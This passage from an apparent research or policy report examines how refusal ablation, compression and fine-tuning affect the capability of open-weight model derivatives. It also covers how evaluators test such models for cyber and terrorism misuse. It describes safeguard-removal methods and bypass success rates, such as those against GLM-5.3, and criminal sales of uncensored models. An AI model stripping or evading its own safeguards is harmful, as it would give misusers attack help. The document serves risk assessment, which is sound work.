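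Compression does more damage to long reasoning. In one example from *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study of five reasoning models, 3-bit compression cut a model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0%, a retained capability of 0.55. The model's reasoning also became 4.5 times as long. This resembles the endless reasoning of the damaged Gemma variants, although the cause is different.

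Even 4-bit compression may be too much for agents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which it lowered scores by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on realistic application tasks. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), 4-bit compression can leave a coding agent's final accuracy unchanged but change how it uses tools and how it fails. The accuracy result covers only the easy and medium problems, because every model scored zero on the hard ones.

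Someone with limited hardware may also do better with a compressed copy of a large model than with an uncompressed small one. The larger Gemma takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits and would take up roughly 7 at 4 bits, less than half the size of the smaller Gemma at 16 bits. If compression hurt it as little as it hurt Llama, the larger Gemma would still score well above the smaller one on MMLU-Pro.

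### Forgetting in published models

Refusal ablation involves no training, so the losses in the ablated Gemma variants are not forgetting in the strict sense. Four of the smaller Gemma's derivatives were fully fine-tuned for other purposes, such as role-play or imitating another model's reasoning. They lost 2.8, 5.7, 11.2 and 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro. The worst of them had a retained capability of 0.72 after training on only 2,300 examples of reasoning from one of Anthropic's Claude models.

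Two of the four had gone through refusal ablation before fine-tuning. Most derivatives that had only a light edit to remove refusals stayed within a point of the parent, which suggests that most of the loss in those two came from the fine-tuning. However, a few heavily edited derivatives lost 10 points or more without that training, so a large loss doesn't prove that fine-tuning was responsible.

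In many cases, a typical refusal edit and good 4-bit compression each lower scores on short tests by at most a point or two, while starting from a smaller parent model lowers them more. But a bad edit or careless fine-tuning can do more damage to an individual model than choosing the smaller Gemma would.

Abliterlitics tested uncompressed weights, but most copies in the census are compressed. If the refusal edit and compression reduce capability independently, the fractions retained after each multiply. A variant that keeps 0.96 of its capability after the edit and 0.98 of the remainder after compression would keep about 0.94 overall. The combined loss might be larger in reasoning models, because heavy compression and some refusal edits both make reasoning longer. Testing the same variant before and after compression would show whether it is.

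### Popularity and quality

The most downloaded derivative of the smaller Gemma was one of the most damaged. It had 796,331 downloads, and the next most popular had 55,337. (The tester calls this a 36-fold lead, but by these figures it is about 14-fold.) It scored 32.4% on MMLU-Pro and 66.0% on GSM8K, while the parent scored 44.0% and 87.0%. It also complied with fewer harmful requests than most of its rivals. Abliterlitics attributes its popularity to a well-known promoter and to the story that an AI agent had built it.

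Many of the model's users may not have noticed the damage. It lost only 2.2 points on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense. People who want casual conversation or fiction have little reason to test school mathematics, and download counts don't distinguish them from people with demanding technical tasks.

Convenience also affects which models people use. One family of models powers 30% of the applications in the census, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family being a default option in a service that installs models with a single command. A better model that is harder to set up can remain obscure.

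Download counts are also a poor measure of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads and found that outdated automatic software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses. To reduce the distortion, they counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses they included only downloads within a year of a model's publication. The totals on Hugging Face's public pages don't include these corrections. Compressed copies make counting harder still, because a download of one could be credited to the copy, the derivative or the parent.

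Capability loss in a popular derivative is therefore weak evidence of how capable the available models are. The same audit includes several less popular derivatives that lost almost no general capability, and a careful user can download those just as easily.

### What offenders use

Lin and colleagues looked for refusal-removed and other uncensored models in working services and found 52 web applications that relied on them, 229 projects on GitHub, and 32 listings on three underground forums. The main uses on the forums were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal services. Some of these activities need little more than a model that doesn't refuse, so weaker mathematics or reasoning would hardly matter.

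Sellers of criminal services have an incentive to exaggerate what they offer. In 2025 The Record quoted researchers who had examined new services sold under the name WormGPT and concluded that their makers had adapted existing models rather than built their own. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar case that the security company Sophos found that August. The seller advertised a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters for $35 to $75 a month. Sophos could not verify these claims about the model, and judged with low confidence that the service was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

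When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware, it supplied source code with an explanation. The researchers did not run the code, so the test shows that the service complied with the request but not whether the code was any good. The test also can't show how much capability the model kept from its parent, because nobody outside the service knows which model the parent was.

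Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes some members of criminal forums who remain sceptical about what AI can do for them, and others who make claims that nobody has confirmed. The scepticism could reflect weak derivatives, poor use of good ones or experience with older models, and forum posts aren't enough to tell which.

Hosting platforms may affect which derivatives offenders can easily find. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals doesn't necessarily fall under that ban. In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another refusal-removed version of GLM-5.3 from the same maker still on the site. The maker claimed that this second version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests,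 but that figure doesn't measure how much of GLM-5.3's ability it had kept.

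## How developers and governments test open-weight models now

Published derivatives range from ruined to almost undamaged, so testing only the released model doesn't show how capable a version a misuser could run. Most recent assessments have nevertheless tested only the released model. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes no tests of a version without refusals. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested only the released versions of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 too.

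Anthropic's researchers went a step further with the next model in the series. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, studied both the released model and ways around its safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, describes the version they made by removing its refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is still the only one of the five with a model trained for a harmful field:

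| Assessment | Model | Versions tested | Evidence on retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Released | None |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Released | None |
| SaferAI, as described by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Released | None |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Released; refusals removed | Science questions |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss | Released; refusals removed; trained for biology or cybersecurity | Scores before and after on several tests |

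### CAISI on GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a version compressed to 8 bits. To check that compression had not done significant damage, the evaluators reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They compared the model with closed US models whose external filters had been switched off, while every model kept its refusal training. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

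| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting security flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was close to the closed models on science questions and far behind on long technical tasks.

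To turn such scores into a single measure, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance. CAISI can then look for an earlier US model of equal ability and count the months between the two releases.

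A single ability score works well for models that improve on all tasks, but less well for damaged derivatives. Under the formula, any two models differ by the same amount on every task, whereas fine-tuning can ruin one skill and leave another intact. An evaluator who used this method on derivatives would need a separate ability score for each field, as CAISI already has for cybersecurity.

CAISI also tested how often GLM-5.2 refuses cyber requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its replies less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, because they measure misuse through prompts alone and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

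Since GLM-5.2 did not refuse these tasks, removing its refusals would probably not have raised its ExploitBench score much. For someone who makes only that change, 21.4% is a reasonable estimate of what the edited model would score under the same conditions, and any damage from the edit would lower that score. The estimate does not hold for someone who can also train the model. According to Vonk, CAISI measured a score of 61.1% on ExploitBench in September for GLM-5.3, which was trained further from the same base. That figure counts the best of three attempts at each task, which may explain part of the rise, but Z.ai's own scores also more than doubled between the two models.

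The biology results are harder to interpret because CAISI's private set of sensitive questions measures whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it includes, but not whether the answer is correct. A fine-tuned model that has lost capability and confidently gives wrong details could therefore look as dangerous as a competent one.

### AISI on short tasks and long attacks

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, and the hardest 8 call for at least ten years' experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

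The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the general ability to sustain a long plan. If a fine-tuned model stalled earlier than its parent, evaluators would also need to run the short tasks to tell whether it had lost some security knowledge or become worse at long tasks.

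Refusals barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI did no special elicitation and says its results probably underestimate the open models slightly. Low prices make more elicitation affordable. A full run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a weakened derivative could spend the savings on extra attempts, although these help less when every attempt fails for the same reason.

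AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success on them is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended organisation.

### SaferAI on refusals

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

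Two models of equal ability can pose very different risks if one refuses and its developer controls access to it. But the results also show that refusals make capability harder to measure. Opus 4.7's unfinished test gives no score for its cyber ability, just as gpt-oss's zero on openly harmful biology questions did not measure its knowledge. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can fix this by removing the refusals. GLM-5.2 hardly needed that on SaferAI's tasks, so its scores there probably reflect its ability fairly well.

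### Anthropic on GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

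Anthropic also had its own researchers use GLM-5.3. One of them set it to work on a popular browser for a day, and this needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Such sessions are closer to real misuse than a benchmark is, but each is a single case run by an expert.

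Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Vonk, each technique was tried 50 times. Giving the model a false cover story had the lowest success rate, and editing the model to remove refusals had the highest. On separate sets of clearly harmful requests, this edit cut the refusal rate from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The edited model did no worse than its parent on science questions, so its retained capability there was about 1.00.

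That evidence is useful because GLM-5.3 is far larger than the models in most studies of refusal ablation. But the edited version may still be worse at building exploits, because an exploit takes many more steps than an exam question, and in smaller models the large losses from refusal ablation appeared in long written solutions.

Running ExploitBench on the model before and after the edit would test this directly, but a count of complete exploits would reveal only large losses. With a success rate of 12% in 410 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 4.5 percentage points. The edit would have to remove more than a third of the model's successes for the loss to exceed that margin. CAISI's scoring would be more sensitive, because it gives partial credit for 16 milestones on the way to an exploit.

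The two scoring methods also explain why GLM-5.3's results on one benchmark differ so much. Z.ai reported 54.4%, CAISI reported 61.1%, and Anthropic's count works out to 12.2%. Dividing a derivative's score from one laboratory by its parent's score from another could therefore greatly overstate or understate how much capability the derivative retained.

Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to its own models. But other testers support the main finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

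### Marginal and absolute risk

Evaluators can use such results to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists, or absolute risk, which is the harm people could do with the model regardless of what other tools they have.

Wallace and colleagues say that results on both absolute and marginal risk contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. On absolute risk, even the maliciously fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. On marginal risk, the researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

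A marginal comparison alone can permit a large rise in risk through many small steps. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten successive releases that each add 2 points would all pass, and together they would raise the best open-weight score by 20 points. A fixed limit on absolute risk would eventually stop the series.

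The actual steps can be much larger. On CAISI's versions of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, the later Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%. Part of the last rise may come from the change in counting. But comparing GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 would leave out the 11 points that Kimi K3 had gained over GLM-5.2 shortly before.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. GLM-5.3 is therefore well behind the frontier, but most criminals can't use Mythos 5 instead, because it is open only to vetted organisations. Their realistic alternatives are other open-weight models, closed models whose safeguards they can bypass, and tools that don't use AI. A model that trails the frontier can still add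 a great deal to what criminals could do with those.

Lost capability can affect marginal risk more than absolute risk. Suppose the best existing derivative scores 55% on a relevant test and a new parent model scores 60%. An undamaged derivative of the new model would add 5 points, but one with a retained capability of 0.95 would score 57% and add only 2. Losing 5% of the parent's ability therefore removes 60% of the apparent increase. The comparison is fair only if evaluators also measure derivatives of the older models. Comparing a damaged new derivative with an undamaged older parent would make the release look safer than it is.

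### How far open models lag behind closed ones

CAISI and AISI both express the position of open-weight models as a lag, the time since a closed model of similar ability came out:

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | General | About 6 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI on GLM-5.2, July | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI on GLM-5.2, July | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
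| CAISI on GLM-5.3, September, as reported by Vonk | Cybersecurity | About 4 |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they rely on different kinds of task. AISI estimated two different lags for the same model, with the longer lag on the longer tasks, although it regards its few ranges as weaker evidence. Easy tests can also hide a gap. GLM-5.2 scored within about 4 points of every closed model in CAISI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, but little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench.

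The gap also depends on when it is measured, because one strong open release can suddenly shorten it, and it then grows until the next. AISI found that open models trailed by 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so its measurements suggest the gap has since narrowed.

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without enforceable safeguards. These estimates are for models as released. A derivative that has lost ability is further behind than its parent, while one successfully trained for cyberattacks may be less far behind.

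### What tampering tests should cover

Casper and colleagues say that judging the real risks of an open-weight release requires testing deliberately modified versions of the model. The threats they list include harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens safeguards, and other changes to the model. They count tests of modified models as one of five areas of technical work that open-weight models need, and they want evaluators to run these tests under realistic conditions. Several of the paper's contributors work at AISI, which has not yet published such a test of GLM-5.2.

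They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful changes harder. A tampering test that reports whether the safeguards failed is therefore not very informative unless it also reports how much computing, data and skill the change took, and how capable the model was afterwards. Anthropic's study reports the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals, about $4,400 by Vonk's account, and one check on capability. TamperBench comes closer to what is needed because it held the loss of general ability below a limit, but it mostly tested models far smaller than GLM-5.3.

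Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A developer can use such a delay to learn how easily people can modify a model only if somebody tries to modify it during that time. Tse and colleagues advise judging a model by what fine-tuning could extract from it, which requires that kind of test.

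### European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks, even if they publish the weights.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers should elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant misusers realistically could, and it lists fine-tuning among the techniques. Their safeguards should also withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model would hardly meet that standard. The code does not require developers to report how much general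 capability a model retains after fine-tuning.

The European Commission's guidelines from the same month set a rule of thumb that people who modify a model become providers with their own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original was trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of specialised chip time to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each chip had performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 1/400 of the threshold.

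These duties therefore do not cover most people who remove a model's refusals or fine-tune it on a small dataset, although other laws still apply to what they do with the result. In practice, the developer of the original model is responsible for anticipating such modified versions.

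## How an estimate could account for lost and recovered capability

A developer estimating the misuse risk from modified versions of its model must decide how capable to assume they are. It could use the original model's full score, or lower that score because modification tends to destroy some ability. The right choice depends on whose behaviour the estimate describes, since large losses occur mostly in versions made by people who were careless or unlucky, and small losses mostly in versions made by people who tested many and kept the best.

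### The case for a discount

An estimate of harm should reflect what people do with a model, and most people don't search for its best version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Those who want a model with its refusals removed may take the first one they find. In the audit of the smaller Gemma, the most popular derivative was one of the most damaged.

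Terrorists seem to choose technology in a similar way. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that terrorists have historically favoured tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt over sophisticated innovations. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (The Decoder) reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches, and that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

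Money also limits the choice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, at $1 million to $10 million. Plotters with ordinary budgets would have to use cheaper methods or derivatives that others had made.

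The case for lowering an estimate to account for lost capability is stronger for long tasks, because a fine-tuned model that is slightly worse at each step can be much worse at the whole task.

### Illustration: a task with twenty steps

Suppose the law firm's agent has to complete 20 steps in a row to file a contract. The parent model gets each step right 98% of the time, and a damaged derivative gets it right 95% of the time. If any mistake ruins the filing, then

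parent: 0.98²⁰ = 67%

derivative: 0.95²⁰ = 36%

Retained capability is 0.97 on a single step but 0.54 on the whole task. A developer that tested only single steps would miss nearly all of the loss.

The formula, from Sinha and colleagues, leaves out recovery from mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two agents. If both caught and corrected half their mistakes, they would succeed 82% and 60% of the time.

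Real agents fail more often on longer tasks, though not exactly as the formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measured a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. The tasks that models complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would make the 80% tasks only about three times shorter. Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, a model that gets through the early part of a task is fairly likely to finish it, and small losses compound less than the illustration suggests.

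*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish that an agent's failure rate declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half its tasks and a 10% chance in the other half. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. By the twenty-first, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, and the average among the tasks still running is about 2.2%, although no task has become easier.

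Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open-weight reasoning models did the same kind of task at two lengths. When the task had twice as many steps, the models were less accurate even on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest single cause. The same step can therefore be harder in a longer task, so a success rate measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones.

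### The case against a discount

Capable misusers choose their derivatives deliberately. Most variants of the larger Gemma model lost little on MMLU-Pro, and anyone can use the published results to find and download one of these. A team that makes its own derivatives can discard the damaged ones, as TamperBench did by capping lost capability, and can try to recover the remaining losses by merging.

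Less capable people can then use the result. In *Guardrails Under Test*, published in the July issue of the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley (2026) accepts nearly all of the argument by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that terrorists' preference for simple tools makes refusal-removed models more attractive to them, because such a model on private hardware is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and no company can monitor its user or close the account.

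Hadley also considers a model's size a logistical barrier rather than a safety feature, because one person with the hardware could offer access to everybody else. A good derivative could then become as easy to use as a poor one, which would remove much of the reason for lowering the estimate based on users' habits.

People who favour a discount can reply that a misuser may not know which derivative is best for a given task. Most published results for derivatives come from short general benchmarks, and the variant with the best MMLU-Pro score may not be the best at a long task. This argument is weaker when the misuser can tell whether the task has succeeded, because they can then compare derivatives on the task itself and give a weak one several attempts.

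### Illustration: three tries

Take the damaged agent that files a contract successfully 36% of the time, and let it start again twice. If the three tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.64³ = 74%

This is higher than the parent's 67% on a single try. The firm benefits only if it can tell which try worked, for instance because the court's computer system rejects a faulty filing. If the fault is a badly worded clause that nobody notices until a dispute, having three drafts of the contract is not much better than having one.

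Whether a user can check a model's answers also matters for misuse. An agent that tries to exploit a flaw in a test system can usually tell at once whether the exploit worked, while somebody following a faulty laboratory protocol may not discover the fault for weeks. When a user can't check the answers, taking a vote among them is a poor substitute for checking. Sinha and colleagues found that combining a model's parallel answers did not reproduce the benefit of using a larger model.

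The figure of 74% is also optimistic because repeated tries tend to fail for the same reasons. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data from repeated runs of AI agents on the same tasks. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent. Setting α to 0.5 in the formula from OpenAI's gpt-oss study, to allow for shared causes of failure, lowers the chance of success in three tries from 74% to 54%. If the agent either always or never succeeds with a particular contract, extra tries don't help, and the chance stays at 36%.

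If the parent also had three independent tries, it would succeed 96% of the time, so the derivative's retained capability would rise from just over half to roughly three-quarters. Comparing a derivative's three tries with its parent's single try would hide the remaining loss.

### Illustration: waiting for a stronger parent

Suppose a parent model scores 60% on a relevant test and its best derivative scores 54%. New open-weight models gain 2 points a month, and each loses the same 6 points when somebody modifies it. Then

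delay = 6 points ÷ 2 points a month = 3 months

After three months, the best new derivative scores 60%. The loss has postponed that level of ability but has not prevented it.

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix security flaws that a stronger model would find. It may also last longer than a plot takes to plan. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorist cases in the United States, about three-quarters of which took 95 days or less to plan. Few of those plotters would have waited three months for a better model, but a plotter who starts three months later has it from the first day.

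Progress also doesn't come at a steady 2 points a month. Z.ai reported that its ExploitBench score rose 30 points in a single release, from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. After that release, a loss of 6 points would have given defenders little benefit. If releases were far apart, making up the same loss could take much longer than three months.

### Losses from prompting and from changed weights

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that stronger models lose less ability when people bypass their safeguards by prompting, and they advise developers not to rely on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe. The loss may follow a different pattern when people change the model's weights. A prompt that gets round safeguards can give the model extra work on every request, which a stronger model may handle more easily. A model whose weights have been changed to remove refusals can answer a plain request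 without that extra work.

How much capability a model loses when its weights are changed depends largely on how well the editing or training was done. A stronger parent model may still be damaged by bad training, and experiments on forgetting disagree about whether larger models lose more or less. A developer therefore can't assume that losses from changed weights will shrink as models improve.

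But these losses are no safer to rely on. Someone who changes the weights can test the result before using it, start again if it is damaged, and copy a good version as often as they like, so they only have to avoid the loss once.

### Is willingness the critical variable?

Hadley argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that within this limit "the critical variable" is the model's willingness to help. The evidence comes from a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley directs, graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Two of the models were derivatives modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

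Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance, and under this measure willingness can matter much more than lost capability. In the earlier example of a model that is 85% accurate, raising compliance from 5% to 95% multiplied the result by about 19, from about 0.04 to 0.81. If the model also lost a tenth of its accuracy, the result would still be 0.73.

Willingness to comply matters most when an evaluator compares a released model with its refusal-removed version. It matters much less when an evaluator compares how much risk two open-weight releases add, because somebody can probably remove the refusals from both. Once both comply with almost everything, the remaining difference is capability, so lost capability can change which one looks more dangerous.

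How much lost capability reduces risk also depends on the type of help. The pilot asked single questions and graded written replies, so it did not test whether a model could carry out a long task. Hadley argues that, for a person drifting into extremism, small pieces of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. A model needs little advanced ability to encourage somebody, so a loss in mathematics or planning would give no reason to lower that part of the estimate. Where accuracy is essential, Hadley accepts that "confident nonsense carries no uplift", where uplift means the difference a model makes to what a person can do. The article recommends measuring willingness and uplift separately, which would also avoid hiding lost capability in a single harm score.

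### Building the estimate

The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind, so an estimate should start by specifying who the misuser is. Zhang proposes describing this person or group by six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 varied widely in how they described possible misusers. Magic described somebody with an undergraduate's computing skills, three months and $1 million of computing. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, or described nobody. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published no descriptions.

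The evaluator then looks for the best derivative that this actor could obtain and run. The search has to cover different parent models, because a damaged derivative of a strong model may outperform an intact copy of a weak one. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others. An actor working at home may not have the hardware to run the largest models, but could still use them if someone offered them as a hosted service.

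The next step is to estimate how much capability the model retains on the harmful task. Dombrowski and colleagues say that a direct test would combine realistic dangerous requests with experts' answers. They know of no such test, and they say that publishing one could itself be a security risk. Evaluators therefore need harmless substitute tasks that require the same abilities. For a long cyberattack, a suitable substitute might be a software task with as many steps and the same kinds of tools, but a short security quiz would not be enough.

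The amount of elicitation should also match the actor's resources. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within a hundred better reflects an actor's time and money, and suggests that evaluators make such choices before testing. Small budgets can understate the danger, since the UK's AISI has found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can generate more text. The evaluator must apply the same limits to both the parent and the derivative.

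After that, the evaluator repairs the derivative by the means available to the actor and tests it again. The final step is a comparison with the best alternative the same actor already has. If P is the parent's score, R is the retained capability before repair, q is the share of the loss that repair recovers, and B is the best alternative's score, then

added ability = P × [R + q(1 − R)] − B

Suppose P is 50%, R is 0.88 and B is 45%. Without repair, the derivative scores 44%, which is below B, so an evaluator who left out repair would wrongly conclude that the release adds no ability. If repair recovers three-quarters of the loss, retained capability rises to 0.97 and the score to 48.5%, so the release adds 3.5 points. With no loss, it would add 5. The gain adds to misuse risk only if the repaired model still complies with harmful requests, and some repairs bring refusals back.

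The alternatives include chatbots that companies host. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, whose investigators obtained workable attack plans from four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes newer results from Tech Against Terrorism, in which three in five models failed its safety test. If a hosted chatbot already gives an actor the same help, a new open-weight release adds little ability for that request. It may still add secrecy, because a hosting company can see what its users ask and block them. A comparison of scores doesn't measure that difference.

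### Novices, skilled groups and states

The same release can justify different discounts for different actors:

| | Novice | Skilled group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative to test | The most popular and the best that are easy to use | The best of many, published or home-made | One trained for the task |
| Repair to assume | Only what the publisher has done | Merging and some retraining | Any known method |
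| Repeated tries | Few, and hard to check | Many, where success is easy to check | As many as are useful |
| Main alternatives | Hosted chatbots and web searches | Other open-weight models and commercial tools | Its own models and experts |
| Discount | Possible, but temporary | Only for measured losses that remain after repair | None |

Lost accuracy is a serious handicap for novices, because they can't recognise a wrong answer. But even an imperfect model may help them a lot. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices who could only search the internet. If a damaged derivative kept 80% of that accuracy, its users would still be about three times as accurate as the novices without a model.

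To estimate the average harm from novices, an evaluator could weight each derivative by how many people use it and apply the resulting discount. Download counts are a poor guide to use, so the weights would be rough. The discount would also need regular review, because one well-made derivative in a convenient application could replace a popular damaged one within weeks. An evaluator concerned about a rare but severe attack should instead test the best derivative that a novice could easily use.

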